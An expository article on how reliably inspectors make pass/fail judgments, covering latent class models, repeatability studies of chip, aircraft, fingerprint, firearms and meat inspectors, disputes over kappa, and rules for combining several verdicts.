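A statistical test of fit may not detect that the model fits poorly. *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* reports simulations based on three medical examples, in which such tests had too little power to detect serious violations at typical sample sizes. A resampling method improved the tests.

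### Letting the error rates vary

Danila, Steiner and MacKay (2012), in *Assessing a Binary Measurement System with Varying Misclassification Rates*, let each part have its own error rate. They assume that the rates of defective parts follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and that the rates of good parts follow another. The five unknowns are the average and spread of each distribution and the prevalence. Estimating them requires at least five verdicts per part. With five verdicts, a part can pass from zero to five times, and the frequencies of these six outcomes must sum to one, so only five are independent.

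In their simulations, the simple model gave badly biased estimates when error rates varied. The new model did better and lost little precision when the rates were constant. But a random sample from a good process still contained too few defective parts to estimate the false acceptance rate well, even with 2,000 parts and ten verdicts on each.

They solve this by taking parts from the reject bin, where defective ones are much more common, and combining the results with the factory's record of how many parts normally pass. Their example uses invented data for a real setting, a machine that inspects blank credit cards. Of the last 2,000 cards, 1,734 had passed. The machine inspected 200 recently rejected cards ten more times each. Of these, 63 passed at most once, 97 passed at least nine times, and 40 passed two to eight times.

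From these numbers, the model estimates that 95% of all cards are good and that the machine passes 6.9% of defective cards and rejects 8.4% of good ones. About 63% of the cards in the reject bin are therefore good. The sample of 200 would contain about 73 defective cards, compared with about ten in a random sample of the same size. Danila and colleagues generally recommend ten verdicts per part and at least 250 parts, the latter to keep the uncertainty in the false acceptance rate reasonable.

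The result still depends on the beta distribution being roughly right. In 2004 Paul Albert and Lori Dodd showed that estimates from such models can be severely biased if the true error rates follow a different pattern, and that realistic studies often can't show which model is correct. Danila and colleagues repeat this warning in their 2014 discussion, and it applies to their own method too.

Akkerhuis (2016), in *Measurement system analysis for binary tests*, proves that without a reference, analysts can estimate false acceptance and false rejection rates only under unrealistically strict assumptions. In his simulations, small departures from those assumptions were likely to cause large biases. He divides the error in pass/fail verdicts into systematic and random components, as engineers have long done for numerical readings, and shows that repeated verdicts reveal only the random component.

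If all inspectors take the upper limit to be 0.57 instead of 0.55, they will pass a part that measures 0.56 nearly every time, just as they would a good one, so no model can distinguish the two from the verdicts alone. Repeated verdicts can, however, show how often an inspector departs from the verdict that a part usually gets. Akkerhuis calls the two probabilities of such a departure inconsistent acceptance and inconsistent rejection, and proposes using them instead of the usual error rates when there is no reference. *Estimation of the random error of binary tests using adaptive polynomials* (Akkerhuis, Erdmann and de Mast, 2019) develops this approach further.

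In AIAG's example, the manual's reference decision agrees with the majority of the nine verdicts on all fifty parts, including parts 22 and 26, which the manual apparently lists wrongly. Its overall error rates of 8.3% and 5.2% are therefore also the rates at which inspectors departed from the majority, and an analyst could have calculated them without measuring any parts. The analyst needs the measured sizes to discover that the majority was wrong about parts 22 and 26.

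### Checking only the doubtful parts

If an accurate measurement exists but is expensive, the factory can use it on a few well-chosen parts. *Assessing Binary Measurement Systems* (Severn, Steiner and MacKay, 2016) describes a gauge that checks 72 dimensions on each camshaft and rejects the camshaft if any is out of specification. The data are again invented but realistic. The gauge inspected 500 camshafts five times each, and 290 passed every time while 29 never passed. A high-precision measuring machine then checked only the 40 that had passed two or three times. All 33 that had passed three times were good, while the seven that had passed twice were a mixture of good and bad.

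These checks raised the estimated false acceptance rate from 6.6% to 9.0% and cut its standard error from 6.9 to 2.4 percentage points, although the factory had measured only 8% of the camshafts. Without the checks, the estimate was too uncertain to be of much use. Checking the camshafts that always passed would have added little, because under the model nearly all of them are good.

Severn and colleagues recommend collecting five verdicts per part, then checking every part that passes two or three times and five parts from each of the other groups. Across a range of simulated gauges, this gave on average 97% of the improvement in the false acceptance estimate that checking every part would have given. When they generated data from a different model than the one they fitted, the situation Albert and Dodd warned about, the estimates had a large bias without checks and almost none with partial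 checks.

In AIAG's example, measuring only the eleven disputed parts would have given the same error rates as measuring all fifty, because all the errors were on those eleven. Nobody could have known that in advance, and if all the inspectors had shared a wrong limit, only measuring parts that always passed or always failed could have revealed it. Five parts from each of these two groups may be too few to find a rare mistake of this kind, so a factory should measure more if it suspects one.

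## What studies of inspectors have found

The inspectors in AIAG's example are made up, but researchers have tested many real ones, including people who check microchips and aircraft, and examiners who compare fingerprints and bullets for the courts. Most of these studies measured how many defects the inspectors found. Far fewer gave an inspector the same item twice and reported how often the verdict changed.

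### Missing the same defects twice

One of the most complete industrial studies, *Studies of Visual Inspection* (Schoonard, Gould and Miller, 1973), tested nine women who inspected microchips at IBM, each with at least six months in the job. All the chips worked electrically, but some had visible flaws, such as a missing drop of solder or two features that touched but shouldn't have. The inspector looked at each chip through a microscope for a few seconds and pressed a button to accept or reject it. A motorised stage then brought the next chip into view.

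Each inspector judged all 990 chips, about 18% of them flawed, in each of four half-day sessions, working at five different speeds. She saw each chip at the same speed in the second and fourth sessions, so Schoonard and colleagues compared her verdicts from those two. On average, inspectors gave the same verdict both times on 97% of the chips, and none scored below 95%. With so many similar chips and so little time for each, they can hardly have remembered many of their earlier verdicts.

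Agreement between inspectors was somewhat lower. All nine agreed on 79% of the chips, and eight of the nine agreed on another 10%. Schoonard and colleagues summarise this as 95%, but that figure is the average size of the majority, so it isn't comparable with the 97%. For the majority to average 95%, the inspectors must have split roughly six to three on the remaining chips, in which case two inspectors picked at random would have agreed on about 92% of all chips.

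These inspectors were consistent but not especially accurate. At their normal speed they rejected 2% of the good chips but accepted 23% of the flawed ones. If every flawed chip had had the same 23% chance of being accepted, and every good one the same 2% chance of being rejected, an inspector would have repeated only about 90% of her verdicts. For her to repeat 97%, more than half of the flawed chips she missed in one session must have got past her in the other too, even if every changed verdict was on a flawed chip.

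Different inspectors also tended to miss the same chips. If their misses were independent, only about 5% of flawed chips would get past two inspectors who each missed 23%. Schoonard and colleagues considered this as a reason to inspect every chip twice, but found that the inspectors agreed too closely for the calculation to hold.

More time helped only a little. At twice their normal speed, the inspectors missed 30% of flawed chips. When they had three times as long as usual for each chip, they still missed 16% and complained that the work was tedious.

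In an informal demonstration in the same article, nine people judged photographs of 38 chips. A chip was defective if one of its drops of solder had lost more than a certain proportion of its volume, and all the chips were close to this limit. The nine accepted 86% of the defective chips and 84% of the good ones, so their verdicts had almost nothing to do with the standard. They had all misunderstood it in the same way, judging the drops by diameter instead of volume. A drop with 80% of the normal diameter looks only slightly small, but if its shape is unchanged it has lost about half its volume.

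### Weapon parts, castings and aircraft

Most industrial studies report only error rates, so they can't show whether inspectors repeat their mistakes. Judi See tested 82 inspectors of nuclear weapon components for Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, and reported the results in *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*. The inspectors checked 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts but also 35% of the good ones.

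That false rejection rate sets a lower limit on how well the inspectors agreed. If all good parts were equally likely to be rejected, two inspectors would agree on about 55% of them. Their actual agreement was probably higher, since some good parts must have looked more suspicious than others.

Inspectors in the study may have judged some parts twice. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014), a set of slides on the study's design, describes 100 small foil tabs from safety-critical components. Each inspector judged all 100, then a subset of 40 that a previous inspector had judged with little or only moderate confidence. If the 40 came from the same 100 tabs, the "140 parts" are 100 parts and 40 repeats. The slides suggest this without stating it, and they don't report how often inspectors agreed with their own first verdicts. That rate would be valuable because the repeated tabs were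 the doubtful ones.

*The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, puts typical error rates for complex inspection tasks at 20% to 30%, a range that dates back to a 1975 book.

Estimated error rates are higher for metal castings, whose rough surfaces people check by eye. In *A probabilistic model to estimate visual inspection error for metalcastings*, Stallard, MacKenzie and Peters (2018) estimate a 35% chance of a false alarm and a 40% chance of a miss. They calculated these rates with a model of how training, working conditions and other factors affect inspection, rather than observing them in a foundry. The inputs came from earlier experiments and their own expertise. Even with the most favourable inputs, the model gives 18% and 30%. These estimates don't measure how often inspectors would disagree with each other.

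Aviation provides direct evidence of large differences between inspectors. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had Sandia test twelve experienced inspectors from four airlines. According to the FAA's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996), each spent two days in a hangar in Albuquerque, inspecting the same retired Boeing 737 and a row of test panels. The panels imitated joints in the aircraft's skin and had 117 cracks of known length running from under the rivet heads.

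The inspectors found between 22 and 77 of these cracks, so the two at the extremes disagreed about at least 55, or nearly half of the total. The crack length that an inspector would detect 90% of the time ranged from 0.16 to 0.36 inches for eleven of the inspectors and was 0.91 inches for the twelfth.

The inspectors also differed in how readily they reported a crack. One found 69 cracks and raised two false alarms, while another found 73 and raised 40. Accepting more false alarms to find a few more cracks might be reasonable in a real hangar, where a technician would check each report with an electronic instrument, but two such inspectors would often disagree about undamaged rivets.

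Some of the variation may come from how the experiment was run. The first six inspectors started with a large panel that had few cracks, and they worked slowly because they were unsure what they were looking for. The organisers moved that panel to the end for the other six. Each inspector also did each task only once, so the results can't show whether the person who found 22 cracks would have found the same ones again.

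A later study of 42 inspectors, again on a Boeing 737, tested different versions of the written instructions. Wenner and Spencer report in *The impact of instructions on aircraft visual inspection performance* that the time taken, the number of faults reported and the number of known faults found all varied widely.

### A solder statistic without a source

There appears to be no traceable source for the claim that solder inspectors in electronics factories agreed with themselves only 44% of the time and that pairs of them agreed only 28% of the time. The closest published work is Keller's *Solder Joint Failure Detection* (1989). Keller investigated failed joints in missile systems and commercial communication products and concluded that visual inspection was subjective, varied greatly between inspectors and was neither effective nor efficient. The article's abstract contains no percentages.

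Another candidate is *Reliability of Attribute Measurement Data*, which describes an AT&T plant in Burlington that had to inspect every solder joint to meet military requirements. The company's quality staff proposed a designed experiment to improve the inspection. The abstract gives no results, and nothing connects the paper with the 44%.

The figures are also hard to believe if they describe two ordinary pass/fail verdicts on each joint. For a joint whose chance of passing is *p*, two independent verdicts match with probability

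$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

which is never less than 50%. An inspector who agreed with himself 44% of the time would be doing worse than someone tossing a coin.

A figure of 44% is possible if it describes something else. It could be the share of joints that received the same verdict in three or more trials, or the inspectors might have chosen among several kinds of defect. It could also cover only rejected joints. Suppose an inspector checks 1,000 joints twice and rejects 72 each time, including 44 that he rejects both times. He has rejected 100 different joints at least once and was consistent on 44% of them, but his two verdicts match on 94.4% of all the joints. Without the original study, nobody can tell which of these the figure describes, so it should not be used as evidence.

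Electronics companies carry out agreement studies. Lopes (2018), in *Improving operator evaluation skills for defect classification*, used attribute agreement analysis to help train operators who decide from camera images of circuit boards whether a suspected defect is real.

### Fingerprints

The largest experiments with repeated items come from forensic science. A fingerprint examiner compares a print from a crime scene with one from a known person and concludes that they match (individualization), that they come from different people (exclusion), or that the evidence is inconclusive. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners about seven months after an earlier study. Each examiner received 25 pairs of prints they had already seen, from a pool of 744.

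The examiners repeated 89.1% of their individualizations (declared matches) and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most of the changed decisions became inconclusive, so examiners seldom switched between a match and an exclusion.

IBM's chip inspectors repeated 97% of their verdicts, a much higher rate than in the fingerprint figures, which show how often examiners repeated a particular conclusion. But most of the matches at IBM were easy acceptances of good chips. The inspectors rejected about 15% of chips. If they changed their verdicts equally often in each direction, they repeated about nine in ten of their rejections, which is close to the fingerprint result.

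### Bullets and cartridge cases

A firearms examiner compares the marks on bullets or cartridge cases under a microscope to decide whether they came from the same gun. The Ames Laboratory at Iowa State University tested such examiners for the FBI and described the results in a report dated October 2020. The report was public from early 2021 until later that year, and lawyers kept using it as evidence in court after that. It was still not public when Dorfman and Valliant (2022) reproduced much of its data in *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study*.

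The laboratory sent each examiner up to six mailings over two years. Each mailing contained 15 sets of bullets and 15 sets of cartridge cases. A set had two items from one gun and a third from either the same gun or another of the same brand and model. Three to seven of every 15 sets were true matches, and each set was independent of the others, so examiners couldn't work out one answer from the rest. They sent everything back with their conclusions, and the laboratory later reissued some packets to the same examiner or a different one. At least one other mailing came in between, to disguise the repeat.

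Examiners chose among six conclusions: identification, elimination, unsuitable for comparison, and three grades of inconclusive. When the same examiner saw the same bullets twice, the two conclusions matched for 79.0% of sets from one gun and 64.7% of sets from different guns. When two examiners saw the same bullets, their conclusions matched for 67.8% of same-gun sets and 30.9% of different-gun sets. The results for cartridge cases were similar.

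The three grades of inconclusive account for part of the disagreement. With the three merged into one category, examiners repeated about 83% of their own conclusions, both for sets from one gun and for sets from different guns. With the same merged category, two different examiners agreed on 72.4% of sets from one gun and 54.6% of sets from different guns.

Much of the disagreement about different guns probably arose because laboratories apply different rules. Some allow an elimination only when the bullets differ in a feature that belongs to a whole model of gun, such as its calibre. In this experiment the two guns were always of the same brand and model, so examiners who followed that rule would have had to call nearly all these sets inconclusive. Other examiners could eliminate them based on finer marks. Two examiners following different rules could therefore disagree about almost every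 set, even if each was perfectly consistent. The published totals don't show how much of the disagreement came from this.

Complete reversals were rare. The table covers the 1,855 occasions on which an examiner looked again at bullets from different guns.

| What happened at the second examination | Number |
|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 1,201 |
| Changed to another grade of inconclusive | 349 |
| Changed between inconclusive and elimination | 246 |
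| Changed between identification and elimination | 7 |
| Any other change | 52 |

Most of the instability therefore concerned whether the marks were clear enough to support a conclusion.

The most serious mistake for a defendant is an identification when the bullets came from different guns. Examiners made 19 such identifications in the first round of this comparison. In the second round, they repeated only two, changed eleven to inconclusive and changed six to elimination. The numbers are small, but a second look by the same person would have exposed nearly all these errors, whereas IBM's chip inspectors mostly overlooked the same flaws again.

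*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) appears to report the accuracy results of the same experiment, since both accounts have 173 participants. It estimates that examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.7% of bullet comparisons and wrongly ruled one out in 2.9%, and that a small number of examiners made most of the errors. Error rates can be this low even when repeatability is poor, because inconclusive answers don't count as errors. In the repeated examinations of bullets from different guns, 63% of the first conclusions were inconclusive.

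### A dispute over what counts as repeatable

The Ames report nevertheless judged the examiners highly repeatable. It found that an examiner's observed agreement was nearly always higher than the agreement expected by chance. For bullets from different guns, the average examiner repeated 63.4% of conclusions, compared with an average of 55.8% expected by chance.

Dorfman and Valliant object that this shows only that kappa is above zero, which Cohen had called trivial. They argue that evidence on which a criminal conviction may depend should reach an observed agreement of at least 90% or a kappa of at least 0.8. They did not have the data for individual examiners, so they drew a line for a kappa of 0.8 across the report's graphs, and the great majority of examiners fell below it.

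Dorfman and Valliant are right about the report's test. Putting the average figures for bullets into the formula gives a kappa of about 0.39 for sets from one gun and 0.17 for sets from different guns. But their requirement of 0.8 is unfair here, because the report calculated agreement separately for the two kinds of set. Within each group every set has the same right answer, which is the extreme case of kappa's dependence on prevalence. Even an examiner who correctly eliminated 95% of the sets from different guns, and erred at random on the rest, would have a kappa of zero. The raw percentages support their criticism better than kappa does.

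The volunteers may not represent all examiners. The laboratory sent packets to 250 people, 173 returned the first one, and only 105 stayed long enough to provide repeated conclusions. If the more careful examiners were the ones who stayed, the profession as a whole is less consistent than they were. But the laboratory also seems to have chosen guns and ammunition that made the comparisons harder than ordinary casework.

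The Ames Laboratory sent the same bullets out again, so different sets of bullets can't explain its results, a serious problem in other tests of examiners. Two bullets from the same gun can carry marks of very different quality, so examiners who are given different bullets may disagree and both be right. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a laboratory that bought two copies of the same proficiency test, with bullets fired from the same guns. The marks were clear enough for definite conclusions in one copy but not in the other.

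Dorfman and Valliant know of only two other firearms studies that measured agreement between examiners. In one, from 2010, pairs of examiners agreed in 84% of their comparisons of the same bullets. In the other, from 2021, the researchers used plastic casts of cartridge cases so that all the examiners saw nearly identical marks, but their conclusions still varied.

### Meat inspection on video

A carcass can't be kept for months until the inspector has forgotten it, so Almqvist, Berg and colleagues (2023) used video recordings in *Evaluating remote post-mortem veterinary meat inspections on pig carcasses*. Two veterinarians at a Swedish slaughterhouse inspected 400 carcasses that assistants had set aside. For each carcass, one veterinarian inspected it in person and the other over a video link, with a technician on site holding the camera and handling the meat. Three to six months later,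 each veterinarian watched the recordings of the 200 carcasses they had inspected in person.

The veterinarians recorded diseases, injuries and other findings, and for most of these their two inspections agreed on well over 90% of carcasses. The most important decision was whether to condemn the whole carcass as unfit to eat. Excluding carcasses they thought the assistants had wrongly detained, one veterinarian made the same decision both times for 91.1% of carcasses (kappa 0.71) and the other for 72.3% (kappa 0.37).

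The method changed along with the date, so this was not a pure repetition. Each veterinarian watched videos that the other had directed, and the less consistent one was at a disadvantage because the videos they watched were nearly two minutes shorter on average. That veterinarian's confidence in their conclusions fell from 4.6 on a five-point scale in person to 3.2 on video, while the other's rose slightly. Some of the changed decisions probably reflect details that the video didn't show.

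Rare findings make the agreement look better than it was. The less consistent veterinarian's two inspections agreed on emaciation in 98% of carcasses, but they produced only four reports of emaciation, each for a different carcass, so the second inspection never confirmed a finding from the first. Almqvist and colleagues describe the agreement for nearly all findings as "almost perfect" based on PABAK, but they acknowledge that agreement on rare findings may not mean much.

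### Agreement with oneself and with others

The next table compares self-agreement with agreement between inspectors. For bullets, it combines all inconclusive findings into one category. The 92% for chips is the estimate derived above. The 75% for pigs comes from a PABAK of 0.50 in an earlier study by the same researchers, in which one veterinarian worked in person and the other by video.

| Items | Same inspector twice | Two different inspectors |
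|---|---|---|
| Microchips (Schoonard and colleagues) | 97% | about 92% |
| Bullets from one gun (Dorfman and Valliant) | 83% | 72% |
| Bullets from different guns (Dorfman and Valliant) | 84% | 55% |
| Pig carcasses, whether to condemn (Almqvist and colleagues) | 91% and 72% | 75% |

People usually agree with themselves more than with others, and simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose inspector A passes a certain part with probability *p*<sub>A</sub> and inspector B passes it with probability *p*<sub>B</sub>. If all their verdicts are independent, then

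$$\text{average self-agreement} - \text{agreement with each other} = (p_A - p_B)^2.$$

A square can't be negative, so in the long run two inspectors can't agree with each other more than they agree, on average, with themselves. AIAG's example has the opposite order only because of chance in a small sample. The size of the gap between self-agreement and agreement with each other shows how far the inspectors' standards or abilities differ. The gap is about five percentage points for the chips and 29 for bullets from different guns, where examiners probably followed different rules.

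The formula assumes that nothing changes between the first and second inspection. If inspectors remember their earlier verdicts, the gap between their agreement with themselves and their agreement with each other will widen. A new method can narrow or even reverse this gap, which may be why one veterinarian's self-agreement was lower than the agreement between the two veterinarians.

There is also little evidence, and only one of the table's rows comes from a factory. Companies that run agreement studies do so for their own use and have little reason to publish a poor result.

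### Borderline items and overlooked ones

Parts in the gray zone can account for a large share of inspectors' errors. At IBM, Schoonard and colleagues had marked 27 of the 990 chips as borderline before looking at any verdicts. When they left out these chips, less than 3% of the total, the overall error rate fell by 29%. The share of flawed chips that inspectors missed at normal speed fell from 23.2% to 16.5%.

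Going by those two percentages, the inspectors accepted about three quarters of the borderline flawed chips. If they had just been unsure, they would have accepted closer to half. They seem to have applied a more lenient limit than the researchers did, which is a different problem from inconsistency and needs a different remedy.

Borderline chips account for much less of the error on the flaws that were hardest to see. Inspectors missed 56% of the chips on which two features touched or one feature was too narrow, and they still missed 53% when borderline chips were left out. Rejecting a chip took little judgment once an inspector had noticed such a flaw, so most of these errors happened because inspectors didn't notice the flaw.

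The FAA's researchers tried to separate these two causes by studying videos of the twelve aircraft inspectors. If an inspector paused at a rivet and moved their head or flashlight for a better view, the researchers assumed that the inspector had noticed something and was deciding whether it was a crack. If the inspector moved straight on, they assumed that the search had found nothing. For most inspectors, search affected performance more than decision did. Two inspectors may well disagree about a long crack that is outside both their gray zones if only one of them examined the rivet.

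Forensic examiners can answer "inconclusive", so their doubtful cases are easier to recognise. When examiners changed a decision about fingerprints, they mostly changed it to inconclusive. For bullets from different guns, 91% of the changes were between grades of inconclusive or between inconclusive and elimination. Examiners who had to choose between match and no match would probably have contradicted themselves more seriously on some of these items.

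Among the pigs, agreement was lowest for findings that depended most on the veterinarian's judgment. Both veterinarians' inspections agreed on tail injuries in at least 93% of carcasses, even though these injuries were among the most common findings.

### Does experience help?

The FAA found that inspectors with more years in aviation did better, as did those who took longer over the whole set of tasks. Time spent on the cracked panels alone did not predict how well someone inspected them. The study had only twelve inspectors, so one unusual person could strongly affect these patterns. Inspectors who did well on one task did not necessarily do well on another, so a factory can't safely identify its best inspectors from a single test.

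IBM's results suggest the opposite, but with even fewer people. In a separate experiment, Schoonard and colleagues tracked the eye movements of inspectors judging slides of chips, and had usable data on both accuracy and eye movements for five of them. The most accurate of the five had the least experience. The two most accurate were also the fastest, at about 2.6 seconds per slide, and needed fewer glances to decide.

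Studies of airport security have used much larger samples. Ann Speed led seven studies of more than 1,000 officers who examine X-ray images of luggage at ten US airports. Her team looked for traits and skills that might identify good screeners, including age, gender, eyesight, general intelligence and performance on standard visual search tasks. No test or combination of tests explained more than 4% of the differences in accuracy.

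All these results concern accuracy, and inspectors could become more consistent with experience without becoming more accurate. The firearms study had the data to examine this, since its participants' experience ranged from less than one year to fifty years, with a median of nine. But the totals that Dorfman and Valliant reproduce aren't broken down by experience, and in 2022 the results for individual examiners were still unpublished.

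## Diagnosing disagreement and combining verdicts

When inspectors disagree, a factory can try to remove the cause or combine several verdicts on each part. Which of these helps depends on the source of the disagreement, and the study that revealed the disagreement usually contains most of the evidence needed to identify it.

### Reading the pattern

| Agreement with oneself | Agreement with each other | Match with the reference | Likely cause |
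|---|---|---|---|
| poor | poor | poor | borderline parts, viewing conditions or lapses of attention |
| good | poor | good for some inspectors at most | different criteria |
| good | good | poor | a shared wrong criterion, or a wrong reference |

Diagnosis starts with self-agreement because inspectors who contradict themselves will also contradict each other, even if they share a criterion. When inspectors use different criteria, they agree with each other less than they agree with themselves. AIAG's three inspectors show no such gap, so getting them to agree on where the limit lies would achieve little.

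iSixSigma attributes poor self-agreement to people who are confused or undecided about the criteria. That fits its own example, in which staff choose codes for defects, but an inspector with a gauge can know the limit perfectly and still waver on a part that lies on it.

To tell borderline parts from lapses, the analyst can check whether inspectors waver on the same parts. AIAG's example has 23 cases of an inspector giving the same part different verdicts. Lapses that could happen on any part would have spread these cases over about twenty parts. They fall on only eleven, all near a limit, so the difficulty lies in the parts. A lapse would more often look like one inspector changing a verdict on a part that everyone else finds easy.

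Poor viewing conditions can make easy parts hard to judge for everyone at one workstation or during one shift. An analyst can discover this only if the team recorded where and when each inspection happened. W. Edwards Deming warned in *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972) that a test result can be much less useful without a record of the conditions, and that even the observer's name or the date may matter.

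When inspectors are each consistent but disagree with one another, the direction of their disagreements helps explain why. If A rejects every part B rejects and some others too, they are probably judging the same property against different limits. If each regularly rejects parts the other passes, they may have different ideas of what a defect is, or each may overlook something the other sees. Sometimes nobody has written the criteria down. Process Excellence Network's *Process Improvement Case Study* describes a cable television service in Brazil that had no standard criteria for judging its broadcast tapes and so had to redo a lot of work.

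If inspectors agree with each other but not with the reference, someone should measure the parts again before blaming the inspectors. A few isolated mismatches suggest mistakes in the reference. Errors that nearly all go in one direction suggest a wrong criterion, as when people at IBM judged solder drops by diameter instead of volume.

iSixSigma treats a problem that several inspectors share as a fault in the process, and one that only a few have as a matter for those individuals. *Acceptance Sampling with Multiple Inspectors* (Franceschini, Maisano and Mastrogiacomo, 2025) describes a test at an Italian haute-couture firm that separates the two kinds of problem. Seven inspectors each had ten minutes per garment to find defects the firm had planted in four garments. Two inspectors found fewer than 70% of the defects, which the firm considers inadequate. Two defects on a trench coat were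 the hardest for the group to find, which is a reason to change how everyone inspects trench coats.

### Rewriting the criteria

When inspectors understand the criteria differently, the obvious remedy is to rewrite the criteria and repeat the study. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents, includes a case adapted from a real quality-improvement project in which this seems to have worked perfectly. Inspectors on an electronics assembly line accepted or rejected circuit boards by eye, and a first study gave a kappa of 0.44. After the project team rewrote the accept/reject criteria, a second study gave 1.00.

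The 1.00 can't be traced any further, because Peng and colleagues keep the project reports private, leave out the names of companies and people, and publish none of the original data. To judge it, a reader would need to know how many boards and inspectors the studies involved, whether both studies used the same boards, and whether kappa compared the inspectors with each other or with a reference.

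The benchmark contains artificial data for the same situation, in which three inspectors judge twenty boards twice. A tally of 90 verdicts that differed from the reference comes between the two studies. In one version, 43 of the 90 concern insufficient solder, so that criterion should be rewritten first. The lowest of the three inspectors' kappas with the reference then rises from 0.29 in the first study to 0.94 in the second.

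In another version, the lowest kappa rises only from 0.46 to 0.55, below the benchmark's pass mark of 0.60. The share of verdicts that match the reference falls from 81.7% to 79.2%, so an analyst who looked only at the lowest kappa would see an improvement even though the group as a whole had got slightly worse. The correct response is to replace visual inspection with an instrument. Under the standard instructions, all 13 AI agents calculated the second kappa correctly but still went on to analyse the factory's reject records.

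Peng and colleagues use the failed version to show that rewriting criteria proves only that the wording has changed. A perfect second score is stronger evidence of improvement. If the original project had two inspectors who judged twenty boards and each rejected half, a kappa of 0.44 would mean that they agreed on 72% of the boards. At that rate, they would agree on all twenty only about once in 700 studies, so luck is a poor explanation for a perfect score.

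If inspectors score 1.00 in a second study after the team rewrites the criteria, the boards may simply have been easier. Without borderline boards, the inspectors could have scored 1.00 under the old criteria too. Reusing the first set doesn't solve this, because the team may have written the new criteria while looking at the disputed boards, and the inspectors may have learned the right answers. The second study therefore needs new boards that are about as hard to judge. To find out whether the new wording made the difference, and not just the extra attention, the team could give it to half of the inspectors while the others continue with the old criteria.

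Inspectors who agree completely on a sample of twenty boards could still disagree on up to 14% of boards in the long run, at 95% confidence. With fifty boards, the limit is 6%. In the benchmark's successful repair, the difference between 0.94 and 1.00 is one wrong verdict out of 120.

The score also can't show that the new criteria are right. A rule to reject boards only if a component is missing would be easy to apply, and inspectors might well reach a kappa of 1.00 while passing every board that had too little solder. If experts also used that rule to set the reference decisions, comparing the inspectors with the reference would not reveal the mistake. The factory would need other evidence, such as boards that customers return or a sample of joints that it tests to destruction.

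### What several verdicts buy

Clear criteria don't remove all inconsistency, so a factory may ask several inspectors to judge each part and go with the majority. If three inspectors are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that at least two of them are right is

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972.$$

A majority vote of five inspectors is correct 99.1% of the time. A majority vote of three takes fewer than three inspections per part on average, because the third inspector has to look only when the first two disagree. That happens on 18% of parts, so the average is 2.18 inspections per part.

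The calculation assumes that every part is equally hard. If *p* is the chance that one inspector is right about a particular part, a majority of three is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³:

| One inspector is right | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|
| 99% | 99.97% |
| 90% | 97.2% |
| 70% | 78.4% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35.2% |
| 5% | 0.7% |

Majority voting strengthens whatever tendency the inspectors already have. If each inspector rejects a part half the time, the majority will too, no matter how many inspectors vote. When they share a wrong criterion, as in the bottom row, voting makes the wrong verdict almost certain.

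An average accuracy of 90% doesn't show how much taking a majority vote will help. Suppose inspectors are always right about 80% of parts and toss a coin on the other 20%. Each inspector is right 90% of the time, and so is the majority. The same is true if they all misjudge the same 10% of parts every time. In both cases, the factory would pay for extra inspections without improving accuracy.

In AIAG's example, 92.4% of the individual verdicts are right once the two apparent mistakes in the reference are corrected. If errors were independent and equally likely on every part, the majority of nine verdicts would be wrong on about one part in 4,000. The majority is actually wrong on two of the fifty parts (numbers 22 and 26).

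Statistical Engineering's *Repeated Inspections* describes the same mistake in planning repeat inspections, where people assume that if one inspection finds 90% of flaws, two must find 99%.

### Reject if anyone rejects

A cautious factory might reject a part as soon as one inspector does. This reduces false acceptances, because a defective part gets through only if everyone misses it, but each additional inspector is another chance to reject a good part. With *m* equally skilled inspectors who make independent errors, the two rates become

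$$\text{false acceptance} = a^m, \qquad \text{false rejection} = 1 - (1-r)^m,$$

where *a* and *r* are the rates for one inspector. The table applies three rules to two kinds of inspector. One makes both errors 10% of the time. The other overlooks 40% of defective parts but rejects only 1% of good ones.

| Rule | False acceptance (*a* = 10%) | False rejection (*r* = 10%) | False acceptance (*a* = 40%) | False rejection (*r* = 1%) |
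|---|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 10% | 10% | 40% | 1% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 35.2% | 0.03% |
| Reject if any of three rejects | 0.1% | 27.1% | 6.4% | 3.0% |

Majority vote is usually the better rule when inspectors miss defective parts and reject good ones at the same rate. If 1% of 10,000 parts are defective, rejecting on a single vote catches about three more defective parts than majority vote but also rejects about 2,400 more good ones. Rejecting on a single vote is worthwhile only if a missed defect costs roughly 900 times as much as a wrongly rejected part.

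Majority voting does little to correct for inspectors who overlook flaws. An inspector who reports a crack has usually seen one, but two colleagues who missed it can outvote them. In this case, the strict rule, which rejects a part if any of the three inspectors does, cuts false acceptances from 40% to 6.4% with a modest increase in rejected good parts. A factory needs to know which error its inspectors tend to make before it picks a rule. It can also treat a single rejection as a reason to measure the part instead of scrapping it.

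*The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986) modelled various ways of combining two inspectors and found that the method changed performance by only 5% to 10%, while the table shows large differences. The results differ because the model first set each inspector's rewards and penalties at the best values for the method in use, whereas the table keeps their error rates fixed. Inspectors who know that one vote is enough to reject a part can be more lenient, which removes much of the difference.

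Adding a second inspection may also make inspectors less effective. When the second person checks only the parts that the first has passed, few defects remain, and people find a smaller share of defects when defects are rare. Each inspector may also rely on the other to catch defects. Franceschini and colleagues quote Deming's remark that "Divided responsibility means that nobody is responsible". They recommend that inspectors work separately and without knowing each other's verdicts, so that each remains fully responsible for their own.

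### Accepting or rejecting a whole lot

Factories often inspect a sample to decide whether to accept or reject the whole lot. Standard sampling plans assume one inspector who never makes a mistake. *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini, 2025) extends the theory to several inspectors who can make mistakes. Its example is a fashion company that receives garments in lots of fifteen, inspects three from each lot, and accepts the lot if at most one of the three is defective.

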